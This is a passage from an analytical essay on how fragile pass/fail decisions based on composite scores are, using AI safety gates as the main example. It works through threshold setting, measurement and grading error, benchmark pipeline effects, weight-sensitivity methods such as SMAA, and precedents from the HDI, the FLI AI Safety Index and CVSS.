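A gate with a fixed threshold avoids part of this problem because each system passes or fails on its own score. If the scale is fixed too, a new competitor can't turn a pass into a fail, and no circle can arise. The gate also uses the size of each result, which Arrow's theorem leaves out. But the designer has to decide how many points each result is worth, and small changes to a test can then matter a lot. Suppose the test of biological misuse consists of yes-or-no questions, and a mistake replaces a fifth of the answer key with coin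 flips. The systems keep the same order on that test, but on average P drops from 82 to 75.6 and Q from 97 to 87.6. Their composite scores fall to 79.4 and 79.7, and both fail.

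## How far can a result near the threshold be trusted?

P's composite score of 81 is one point above the threshold of 80. Whether that point means anything depends on how precisely the tests measured the score and how well justified the threshold is. A pass or fail result usually makes the score look more precise, and the threshold better justified, than they are.

### Where a threshold comes from

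Many thresholds are round numbers, such as the 90% pass rate for Chinese chatbots or the 0.8 above which the Composite Reliability Score recommends minimal supervision. A round number is easy to remember, and people are less likely to suspect that it was picked to suit a particular system than if the threshold were 78.5. But a round number can be chosen without evidence that it separates safe systems from unsafe ones, so it is hard to argue that a threshold of 79, which would let R pass, would have been worse.

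A threshold based on a reference system, like those for most AILuminate grades, rests on actual measurements. But those measurements show what is normal, which is acceptable only if the reference system is acceptable.

Many licensing boards use expert judgement to set the pass mark of a professional exam. The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel pictures a borderline candidate, somebody only just good enough to practise. Each expert then estimates, question by question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the borderline candidate's expected score, averaged over the panel:

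T = (1/J) Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼₖ

Here J is the number of experts and pⱼₖ is expert j's estimate for question k. Suppose five experts each estimate every question on a 100-question test, and their totals are 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84. The threshold is 80, but its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 1.4 points, so another panel of similar experts could easily have set it at 79 or 81.

The same procedure would work for an AI safety test, with a barely acceptable system in place of the borderline candidate. But examiners of doctors have usually supervised many borderline candidates and can look up how earlier candidates did on each question, while hardly anyone has comparable experience with AI systems that turned out to be just safe enough.

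A developer can also derive a threshold from a limit on harm. Suppose it will accept at most $10 million of added damage a year from one kind of cyberattack, and it expects 1,000 attempts a year, each causing $1 million of damage if it succeeds. The system may then raise the chance of success by at most 10 million / (1,000 × 1 million), or one percentage point. If a successful attack costs $3 million instead, the limit drops to a third of a percentage point. The developer also has to find out which test score corresponds to that increase.

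Such a threshold, like weights based on harm, needs damage estimates that are hard to get, and most published frameworks don't set one. In its July 2026 review of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, which makes it hard for the public to check what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

### How much of a score is luck

A test uses a sample of all the prompts that a system might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If indicator i is the percentage of nᵢ independent tests that a system passes, the standard error of the composite score is

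SE = √(Σ wᵢ² × xᵢ(100 − xᵢ) / nᵢ)

The table applies this to the three invented systems, with equal weights, 100 tests per indicator and the usual normal approximation.

| System | Score | Standard error | Chance that a repeat reverses the result, if the measured scores are the true ones | The same chance, if the first test may also have been off | Tests per indicator to get the first chance down to 5% |
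|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81 (pass) | 2.0 | 31% | 36% | 1,040 |
| Q | 82 (pass) | 1.6 | 10% | 18% | 170 |
| R | 79 (fail) | 2.0 | 31% | 36% | 1,080 |

P has a 31% probability of failing the repeat, which happens if it loses more than one point, or about half a standard error. The second probability is higher because nobody knows the true scores, and luck may have raised or lowered the first test's scores too.

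P is therefore among the least certain of the three, although its balanced results make it the least sensitive to the weights. Q is the most sensitive to the weights, but its score has the smallest error because results close to 100 vary less from sample to sample than results near 50. Its 44 on conduct as an agent accounts for 62% of the variance that remains. Q would usually pass again if the test were repeated, so repeating it would not reveal the problem with letting Q pass.

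The formula assumes independent tests, but evaluators often write several variants of the same prompt. Suppose the 100 tests for each indicator consist of 20 groups of five variants, and results within a group correlate at 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. P's standard error rises to 3.4, and its chance of failing a repeat rises to 38%. These are the values P would have if evaluators had run only 33 independent tests per indicator.

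Averaging the indicators cancels some of the luck in each score. A system with a true score of 85 on all four indicators would pass a composite threshold of 80 more than 99% of the time. If it had to score at least 80 on each indicator, it would pass only about three quarters of the time, because one unlucky result is enough to fail it.

Larger samples help, but a system near the threshold can still get the wrong result. The Chinese rule requires that 90% of the answers to 1,000 questions be acceptable. A chatbot that answers acceptably 91% of the time would still fail about one test in eight, and one that answers acceptably 89% of the time would pass about one in six.

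Lower failure rates take more prompts to verify. A system that gives a dangerous answer to 3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of answering 100 prompts without a failure, so a clean record on 100 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, AILuminate's limit for "Excellent", takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

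In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI agents. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the difference was either within the sampling error or under two percentage points, so the data couldn't establish a winner. Two of the top entries had solved 396 and 394 problems, or 79.2% and 78.8%. A pass mark of 79% would have passed the first and failed the second because of a two-problem difference.

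### Errors that more tests don't remove

Running more tests reduces sampling error but not grading error. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 3% of good answers and wrongly passes 3% of bad ones. A system with a true composite score of S then averages a measured score of 3 + 0.94S. P's 81 becomes 79.1 and fails, while Q's 82 becomes 80.1 and barely passes. With 10,000 tests per indicator instead of 100, P would fail almost every time, despite a true score above the threshold.

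Real graders can disagree enough to change which agent ranks first. AgentRewardBench contains agents' attempts at tasks on websites, with verdicts on whether they succeeded. Huang reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when experts grade the attempts, but GPT-4o ranks first when the language model GPT-4o-mini grades them.

The software around a test can cause much larger errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on them. They checked every stage between the question and the score, including the wording of the prompt, the length limit on answers, the program that extracts the answer, and the rule for unreadable answers. They found 15 kinds of failure. The table shows how much changing one setting changed the score in four cases.

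| Benchmark and model | What differed | Score with the first setting | Score with the second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Answers limited to 5 tokens (word fragments), or to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | The whole answer must match, or only its beginning | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | Unreadable answers left out, or counted as wrong | 100% | 0.2% |
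| RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 | Scored from the written answer, or from the probability of each option | 45.7% | 86.6% |

In the first case, the service that ran GPT-5.4 didn't accept limits below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. In the third case, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct.

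These are the extremes, and typical effects are smaller. Changing how the answer was extracted from the text changed the median affected model's score by 1.3 percentage points. On a task about recognising attack techniques, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores under three prompting styles was 7 points. Losing 7 points on one of four equally weighted indicators still lowers the composite score by 1.75 points, which is enough to make P fail.

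The direction of the error also matters. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities counts in the model's favour, and a failed request looks like inability. Evaluators would presumably investigate if a leading model scored 0.3%, but they might not investigate a score that was 7 points too low, because it would look ordinary.

Standardising the software makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't settle which score is right. When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with uniform settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one benchmark's ranking. They offer their own settings as a way to diagnose problems and acknowledge that other settings are defensible. The documentation alone wasn't enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined.

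For P, the two kinds of error combine roughly like this:

SE = √(384/n + τ²)

Here n is the number of tests per indicator, and τ is the typical shift in the composite score from one reasonable set of graders, prompts and software to another. If τ is only one point and n is 100, P has a 32% chance of failing a repeat with a different reasonable set-up. If n is 10,000, the chance is still 16%.

### How OpenAI lost a grade over 0.03 points

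The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, provides two real cases. The index grades companies and is not a release gate, but it converts a composite score into a grade, and press coverage tends to lead with the grade.

For the July 2026 edition, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and used their own judgement to weigh the indicators. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. On the index's scale, a B is worth 3.0, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0.

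In the published overall grades, a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). The last column shows the grades companies would get if FLI rounded to the nearest grade instead.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026, nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
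| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D- |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 (F) | F |

With a different rounding rule, six of the nine grades would change, and only Mistral would still fail. The rounding rule therefore matters more here than most choices of weights would.

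OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the two editions, from just above the C+ line to just below it. Larger drops of 0.07 for Google DeepMind and 0.11 for Alibaba Cloud did not change their grades. The July report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

If all seven experts had graded all six domains, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. Not every expert graded every domain, so two might have been enough. The panel and the evidence had also changed since December. The Future of Life Institute's December report used eight experts and 35 indicators. By July, two of those experts had left and a new one had joined. A drop of 0.03 is far too small to show that OpenAI's safety practices got worse, and it doesn't show that they held steady either.

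xAI's failing grade depends on the weights. The company got a D in two domains (safety frameworks and information sharing), a D- in risk assessment and an F in the other three. FLI doesn't publish the scores behind the domain grades, but a D means at least 1.0 under the strict rule. That rule must apply to the domains as well, because with rounding to the nearest grade, Z.ai's domain scores could not average more than 0.82, and its overall score is 0.88.

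Since xAI's overall score is 0.65, its six domain scores add up to about 3.9. The two D domains contribute at least 2.0 of this, which leaves at most 1.9 for the other four. Each domain normally has a weight of 16.7%. Adding 6 percentage points to each of the two D domains and taking 3 from each of the others changes the overall score by at least

0.06 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 1.9 = 0.063

Even allowing for rounding in the published figure, the new score is at least 0.71, just above the 0.7 needed for a D-. So a modest change in the weights would turn xAI's fail into a bare pass. Someone could defend that change by arguing that published frameworks and disclosures are easier to verify than a company's plans for existential risk.

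Putting xAI on the other side of the D- line would not change the larger finding that its score has nearly halved since December. That fall is ten times as large as xAI's distance from the line. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists only whole letter grades on its web page, with D at 1.0. Under a strict reading of that scale, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would fail too.

### How many countries are in the wrong group

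The Human Development Index (HDI) has sorted countries into groups for decades, so researchers have been able to study how far its thresholds can be trusted. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person on a scale from 0 to 1. A country currently counts as medium from 0.550, high from 0.700 and very high from 0.800.

These round cut-offs come from a reference group. According to the *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), 0.700 is the HDI of an imaginary country that was at the median on every component in 2004–2013. The other two cut-offs come from the quartiles in the same way. UNDP has kept all three fixed since 2014. As countries developed, more of them crossed the cut-offs, and 82 of 193 countries and territories are now in the top group.

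India moved into the high human development category in December 2026, when its HDI rose from 0.699 to 0.700, the smallest change that three decimals can show. Its rank stayed at 127, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026) quotes a UNDP statement calling the move a significant milestone after almost two decades in the medium group. For a country with an HDI of 0.700 and a life expectancy of 72, less than three extra months of life expectancy would raise the HDI by 0.001 if schooling and income stayed the same, and an ordinary revision of the population statistics can easily be that large.

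In *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer (2011) estimated how many countries an earlier version of the HDI may have put in the wrong group, looking at three sources of error separately. The choice of cutoffs was the largest source and could account for 34% of countries being misclassified, compared with 21% for revisions of the formula and 11% for later updates to the data. These figures can't be added together, because more than one source can affect the same country. They also don't apply directly to today's index, which has a new formula and new cutoffs.

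They advised dropping the groups because the cutoffs seemed arbitrary and gave governments a reason to adjust the statistics they report. UNDP kept the groups but changed how it set the cutoffs. An index can do without groups because readers can look at the scores instead, but a safety gate needs a cutoff to decide which systems pass. It can still require a margin above the cutoff or send close cases to a reviewer.

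## How is the fragility of a pass or fail measured?

Analysts can test whether a margin above the cutoff is wide enough by varying all the design choices at once and counting how often the result flips. They can also calculate the share of weightings under which a system passes, find the smallest change of weights that reverses the result, or check whether any weighting would reverse it. These checks take little computation because they reuse the test results and repeat only the arithmetic.

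### Varying every choice at once

Uncertainty analysis treats each debatable choice as a random draw. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set it out for composite indicators in 2005. Applied to a gate, it goes like this:

1. List the choices (scale, weights, aggregation rule, threshold) and the defensible options for each.
2. Draw one option for each choice at random, and shift each test result by a random amount that matches its measurement error.
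3. Recompute the composite score and note whether the system passes.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count the share of draws that reverse the official result.

If the true share is around one third, 1,000 draws estimate it to within about three percentage points.

The count doesn't show which choice caused the reversals. Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do. Let Y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The first-order index is

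Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance in results that would disappear, on average, if everybody agreed on choice i. It has the same form as Paruolo's main effect, except that Xᵢ is now a decision by the designer instead of a test result. The total-effect index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

and gives the share that would remain, on average, if people settled everything except choice i. A total effect well above the first-order index means that the choice matters mainly in combination with others.

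A small case shows the difference. Take the three invented systems with two aggregation rules, two weightings and the threshold of 80:

| System | Arithmetic, equal weights | Arithmetic, 20/20/30/30% | Geometric, equal weights | Geometric, 20/20/30/30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81.0 (pass) | 80.8 (pass) | 81.0 (pass) | 80.8 (pass) |
| Q | 82.0 (pass) | 79.2 (fail) | 78.2 (fail) | 75.0 (fail) |
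| R | 79.0 (fail) | 80.6 (pass) | 78.6 (fail) | 80.2 (pass) |

P passes every time, so there is no variance to explain. R's result depends entirely on the weights, which have a first-order index of 1. Q passes only if the designer picks both the arithmetic mean and equal weights. Each of those choices has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total effect of 2/3, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance. Changing either choice alone from the published formula makes Q fail. If the starting point is instead the geometric mean with unequal weights, neither change alone affects the result, so someone who varied one choice at a time might call Q's fail robust.

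The OECD handbook runs the full procedure on its technology index for 23 countries. It varies the scale, the aggregation rule, the weighting method, which of 20 experts sets the weights, and whether to leave out one indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The aggregation rule alone explained 24.5% of the variance in that average shift, and the weighting method alone explained 3.8%. With interactions included, the weighting method's share rose to 32.7%. The Netherlands ranked from 6th to 16th, depending on the aggregation rule and weighting method. Fixing the arithmetic mean as the aggregation rule made the ranking much more stable, and most of the remaining uncertainty came from the weighting method and the choice of expert.

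Normalisation explained almost none of the variation in either analysis. That result probably doesn't carry over to gates, because the handbook's output was a country's rank rather than a pass or fail. In an earlier example, min-max scaling cut P's score from 81 to 42.8, so P would fail if the pass mark stayed at 80, whatever happened to its rank.

The indices need more recomputation than the simple count, roughly n(k + 2) runs for k choices, with n in the hundreds or thousands. Five choices and n = 1,000 require 7,000 runs, but a laptop evaluates the formula almost instantly. Listing the choices is harder. Paruolo and colleagues call the approach "invasive" because the analyst must model every source of uncertainty explicitly.

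### The share of weightings that let a system pass

When people disagree mainly about the weights, an analyst can use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a family of MCDA methods for cases where nobody can, or wants to, fix the weights. The analyst draws many sets of weights, applies the formula with each and counts the outcomes. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists the main versions, including SMAA-2 for rankings and SMAA-TRI for sorting options into classes. With only two classes, pass and fail, the output is a system's *acceptability*, the share of all admissible sets of weights under which it passes.

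With four indicators and an arithmetic mean, we can calculate a system's acceptability exactly. Every possible weighting is a point in a triangular pyramid, where each corner puts all the weight on one indicator and the centre weights them equally. A plane separates the weightings under which the system passes from those under which it fails. If all weightings are equally likely, the acceptability is the share of the pyramid's volume on the passing side.

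Q fails near the corner where conduct as an agent has all the weight, since its score there is 44. Moving from that corner towards the one for biological misuse raises the score from 44 to 97, and it reaches 80 after (80 − 44)/(97 − 44) = 36/53 of the way. On the edges towards cyber misuse and honesty, it reaches 80 after 36/51 and 36/48. The failing weightings therefore fill a smaller pyramid with edges of those lengths, and its share of the volume is their product:

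36/53 × 36/51 × 36/48 = 36³/(53·51·48) = 0.36

So Q passes under 64% of weightings. P also fails only near the conduct corner, and the same calculation gives 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18, so its acceptability is 94%. R is above 80 at two corners and below it at the other two. Its passing share is the volume of a pyramid that starts at the honesty corner and extends past the conduct corner, minus the part that sticks out:

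8³/(18·16·2) − 6³/(16·14·2) = 0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41

An acceptability of 64% describes how much agreement on weights the pass requires, not the probability that Q is safe or that passing it is the right decision. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion measure that I find more informative for a case like this, the central weight vector, which is the average of the weightings that favour an option. For Q's pass, it is 29.5% on biological misuse, 29.1% on cyber misuse, 28.5% on honesty and 12.9% on conduct. A company that plans to let Q run unattended would have a hard time defending such a low weight on conduct.

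SMAA-TRI does the same for ELECTRE TRI, the sorting method that compares each system with a fixed profile. *The Financing of Innovative SMEs* (2013) develops credit ratings for small firms and uses SMAA-TRI to check how stable each firm's class is when the weights vary. For the invented systems, suppose the profile is 80 on every indicator with a one-point margin, all weightings are equally likely, and so are all required majorities from 50% to 70%. Without a veto, P passes in every draw, Q in 78% and R in 35%. With a veto set 20 points below the profile, Q fails in every draw, because a veto applies regardless of the weights.

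When regulators approve several systems at once, they can count how often each complete list of results occurs, as *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020) proposes. The paper points out that if an analyst instead puts each system in the class where it lands most often, the combined list may not be the result of any likely set of parameters.

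### The smallest change that reverses the result

Acceptability covers weightings that are nowhere near the published one. It can also be useful to ask how far somebody would have to move from the published weights before the result flipped. For an arithmetic mean, the cheapest way to fail a passing system is to move weight from its best indicator to its worst. For a failing system, it is the other way round. Each percentage point moved changes the score by one hundredth of the gap between the two results, so the required shift is

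δ = |S − T| / (highest result − lowest result)

If the indicator that gives up weight runs out, the next best choice supplies the rest. With equal weights at the start, the results are:

| System | Score | Acceptability | Smallest reversing change | Where the weight moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81 (pass) | 94% | 33 points | From both misuse indicators to conduct |
| Q | 82 (pass) | 64% | 3.8 points | From biological misuse to conduct |
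| R | 79 (fail) | 41% | 5.6 points | From biological misuse to honesty |

For the two passing systems, the figures are the points at which the score reaches 80 exactly, so any further shift makes them fail.

Q passes under nearly two thirds of all weightings, but moving less than four points of weight from the published equal weights can make it fail. This is because equal weights lie close to the boundary between passing and failing, while most of the weightings that pass it lie further away, where conduct counts for little. If there is a good argument for the published weights, the smallest change is the better measure, because it shows how precise that argument has to be. If the designer chose equal weights for lack of a better idea, acceptability is more relevant.

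Neither number covers measurement error, which is the greater risk to P's pass.

### Passing under every weighting

The strictest check is dominance, which requires a system to pass under every possible set of weights. If the weights are unrestricted, all the weight can go on the system's worst indicator, so the system passes this check only if every result reaches the threshold. This is equivalent to the minimum rule, and P, Q and R all fail it. R's fail on the composite also depends on the weights, since a designer who cared only about honesty would pass R.

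The check is more useful when the weights are limited. A weighted average is linear in the weights, so its lowest value occurs at a corner of the allowed region, and the analyst needs to compute the score only at those corners. P passes under every weighting that gives each indicator at least 12.5%. For Q, that minimum must be 23.7%, which allows little except equal weights. R fails under every weighting that gives each indicator more than 22.2%. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) calls the general version a necessary assignment, meaning that every model compatible with the decision-maker's stated preferences puts the option in the same class.

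### What AI papers report

Papers on AI scores seldom use these measures. Many instead report a rank correlation, which can be high even when some results reverse. Rost tests the Sentience Readiness Index with a geometric mean in place of the arithmetic one and reports a rank correlation of 0.982, but doesn't report how many tiers change. Recalculating the index this way from the published category scores puts about eight of the 31 jurisdictions in a lower tier, including Australia, Canada and France. None moves up, because a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic one. Scores can also cross a tier boundary when the scoring is repeated. The United States ranged from 38.5 to 50.3 across runs, on both sides of the boundary at 40, although the paper describes its tier as unchanged.

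Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, come closer to what a gate needs. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for language technology, such as training text, models and dictionaries. They multiplied each of the six weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, repeated this 1,000 times, and also tried equal weights. Then they counted how many languages stayed in the same band of scores:

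| Band under the default weights | Languages | Stay in band, random weights | Stay in band, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 10 | 2,403 | 96.7% | 82.1% |
| 10 to 20 | 518 | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| 20 to 50 | 1,444 | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| 50 to 100 | 194 | 96.6% | 94.3% |

The other 3,609 languages score 0 under any weighting. Among the rest, about 9% change band in an average random draw, although the mean rank correlation is 0.989. With equal weights, the correlation is still 0.959, but about 22% change band. Quoting only the 96.7% for the lowest band would make the index look less fragile than it is. Correlations can also overstate fragility. Within the 10–20 band, the correlation under equal weights is only 0.220, yet four in five languages stay in the band.

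These bands are descriptive, and nobody's approval depends on them. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) studies a program that is closer to a gate because it sorts software into benign, suspicious and malicious. A language model lists claims about a file, each with a category and a severity. A formula multiplies each claim's category weight by its severity factor, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In each of 200 draws, Choi randomly varied all eleven category weights by up to 50%, then refitted the threshold on separate files with known labels. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on benign and malicious files) varied by 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points across the middle 90% of draws, depending on the language model.

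Refitting the threshold makes sense here because the weights in this formula don't sum to 1, so raising all of them would push more files over a fixed threshold without changing their order. A safety gate usually has no set of systems known to be safe or unsafe, so nobody could refit its threshold this way, and a reweighting would probably flip more results. The spread in accuracy can also understate the number of reversals. If new weights make the program miss ten malicious files but catch ten others it had missed before, 20 results have changed and accuracy stays the same.

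In the one direct count Choi provides, two versions of the scoring policy, applied to the same stored claims, agreed on only 4,682 of 9,456 labels, or 49.5%. This overstates the effect of changing the weights alone, because the versions also differ in their thresholds and in whether they use the model's confidence and a set of fixed rules. Some of the disagreements are presumably between "suspicious" and "malicious", which both raise an alert. The comparison needed no new calls to the language models, two of which their provider had already withdrawn. A developer who keeps the result on every indicator can therefore run such a check years later.

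Campello and colleagues applied SMAA to the Global AI Index, in which the media company Tortoise ranked 62 countries on seven criteria. The largest weights in the 2023 edition were 26% for research and 24% for commercial ventures. Under random weights, the United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places in the weighted-sum ranking, but the United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th. It stayed 4th when the random weights had to follow Tortoise's order of importance. Moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap 5th and 6th place, which would have changed which of them qualified for a grant open to the top five countries.

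Campello and colleagues also build a new ranking by comparing each pair of countries across the draws and taking the majority result. They argue that this ranking is more robust than Tortoise's because it is closer to the random rankings, but it is closer partly because they derived it from the same kind of draws.

### Who chooses the weightings to try?

The main objection to all these methods is that they still depend on an arbitrary choice. Somebody has to decide which weightings to try and how likely each is, and that decision can determine how fragile the result appears. In Rost's index, moving the two largest weights by five points changes at most two tiers, while an extreme reweighting changes ten. An author can therefore make an index look robust by testing only small changes to the weights.

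Treating all weightings as equally likely sounds neutral, but half of all possible weightings of four indicators put more than 50% on a single one, which few people would defend. Even "random weights" is ambiguous. Campello and colleagues draw each weight independently between 0 and 1. Dividing such weights by their sum, as a gate with a fixed threshold requires, gives a different mix from choosing points evenly in the pyramid. The table shows the exact acceptability of the invented systems under several definitions:

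| Weightings tried | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally likely | 94% | 64% | 41% |
| Four random numbers from 0 to 1, divided by their sum | 99% | 61% | 34% |
| At least 10% on each indicator | 99.8% | 68% | 35% |
| At least 20% on each indicator | 100% | 83% | 9% |
| Biological misuse ≥ cyber misuse ≥ conduct ≥ honesty | 100% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Conduct ≥ biological misuse ≥ cyber misuse ≥ honesty | 83% | 0.5% | 39% |

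P does well on every line. Q's acceptability ranges from near zero to near the maximum depending on the definition, so the objection is serious for Q, and anyone who quotes a single figure for it should also give the definition.

One reply is to agree on the range before anyone sees the results. The range is still a judgement, but nobody can then choose it to make a particular system pass or fail. This works better if the developer isn't the only one choosing. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) similarly argues that sensitivity analysis isn't enough for models used in policy. It proposes seven rules for "sensitivity auditing", building on earlier work that called for review by stakeholders as well as by other scientists.

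Another response is to ask people only for the order of the weights. It is easier to say that biological misuse matters more than honesty than to say it matters 1.7 times as much. In *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019) had experts from universities, industry and government compare indicators in pairs, then used SMAA on the models compatible with their answers. Such constraints are linear, so software can sample the allowed region efficiently with a random walk called hit-and-run, which *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) also uses. But in the last two lines of the table, moving conduct from third place to first changes Q from a nearly certain pass to a nearly certain fail. Leaving out the numbers therefore doesn't resolve the problem for stakeholders who disagree about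 the order, although it shows them exactly what they disagree about.

The third reply is to drop the probabilities and report the lowest and highest scores within the agreed range of weights. If each weight may be anywhere from 15% to 35%, P scores between 80.6 and 81.4, Q between 76.4 and 87.6, and R between 75.8 and 82.2. P passes throughout the range, but the results for Q and R are fragile. This method doesn't require anyone to judge how likely each weighting is, and a reader can check the two extremes by hand. The drawback is that a single implausible weighting can decide the verdict, and in a wide enough range almost every result is fragile. A gate that requires the lowest score to pass therefore needs a range whose most extreme weightings people are prepared to defend.

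## What happened when other fields tied decisions to composite scores?

In three of the four fields described here, the people in charge eventually rebuilt the score. In software security and engineering, they replaced formulas with tables drawn up by experts, and the US government capped the star rating of hospitals with poor safety results. Europe's car safety rating has had a minimum for each area since 2009.

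### Software flaws and the 4.0 line

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an association of security response teams called FIRST, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the *User Guide* for version 3.1, the payment card industry adopted CVSS in September 2007 and has since required merchants who process cards to show that none of their systems has a flaw that scores 4.0 or higher.

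For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the formula in version 3.1 is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × X × P × U

rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10. The first part measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If there is no damage, the whole score is 0. The second part measures how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be (V), how complex the attack is (X), what privileges it takes (P) and whether a user has to do something first (U).

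Suppose anyone with an ordinary account can read a few confidential records over the internet. The flaw scores 4.3, so the merchant fails. If a user has to click a link first, U drops from 0.85 to 0.62, the score falls to 3.5 and the merchant passes. Assessors often disagree about such details, and they don't always repeat their own judgments. When 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities a second time, 68% gave different severity ratings.

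The formula also drew criticism. In December 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* that organisations misuse the score as a measure of risk, according to IBM's summary. One of the institute's researchers wanted to replace the system (TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*). NIST (2022), the US standards agency, acknowledged that the equation has unintuitive features that the specification doesn't justify.

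NIST then tested the equation. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, compared it with the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS and found that it represents their opinion, as far as the study could measure. Spring had also co-written one of the critiques, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), so he was unlikely to overlook the equation's faults. But agreement with experts doesn't show that high-scoring flaws do more damage. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* reports no correlation between the scores and the flaws that attackers exploit in practice.

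FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) dropped the equation. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes what replaced it:

1. The designers sorted about 15 million possible descriptions of a flaw into 270 groups.
2. Experts compared descriptions that represented the groups.
3. The designers used these comparisons to put the groups in order of severity.
4. Experts decided where in this order each severity band begins, so that the bands would match those of earlier versions.

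The last step kept the old cut-offs in use after the formula that produced them was dropped. *CVSS v4*, from the institute's security response centre, CERT/CC, goes further by treating the groups as a decision table that assigns a severity band directly, without a numerical score.

The card industry's gate has changed less. Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, a vendor's documentation, lists versions 3.1, 3.0 and 2.0 as the sources for card scans, in that order, and doesn't list 4.0. The gate has two features that limit the damage a bad formula can do. A single failing flaw fails the whole scan, so a merchant can't offset it with clean results elsewhere. The industry's standards council, PCI SSC, also overrides the score in both directions. Default passwords fail a scan automatically, while a flaw that only lets an attacker crash a system doesn't count as a failure,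 even though it can score 7.5, because it exposes no card data.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has built an AI score on top of CVSS. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. It rates flaws in AI agents, on the idea that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that acts by itself. The formula is

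AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × t] × m

Here B is the CVSS 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten equally weighted factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier t is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that an exploit works and 0.5 if an exploit is only theoretical. The multiplier m is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

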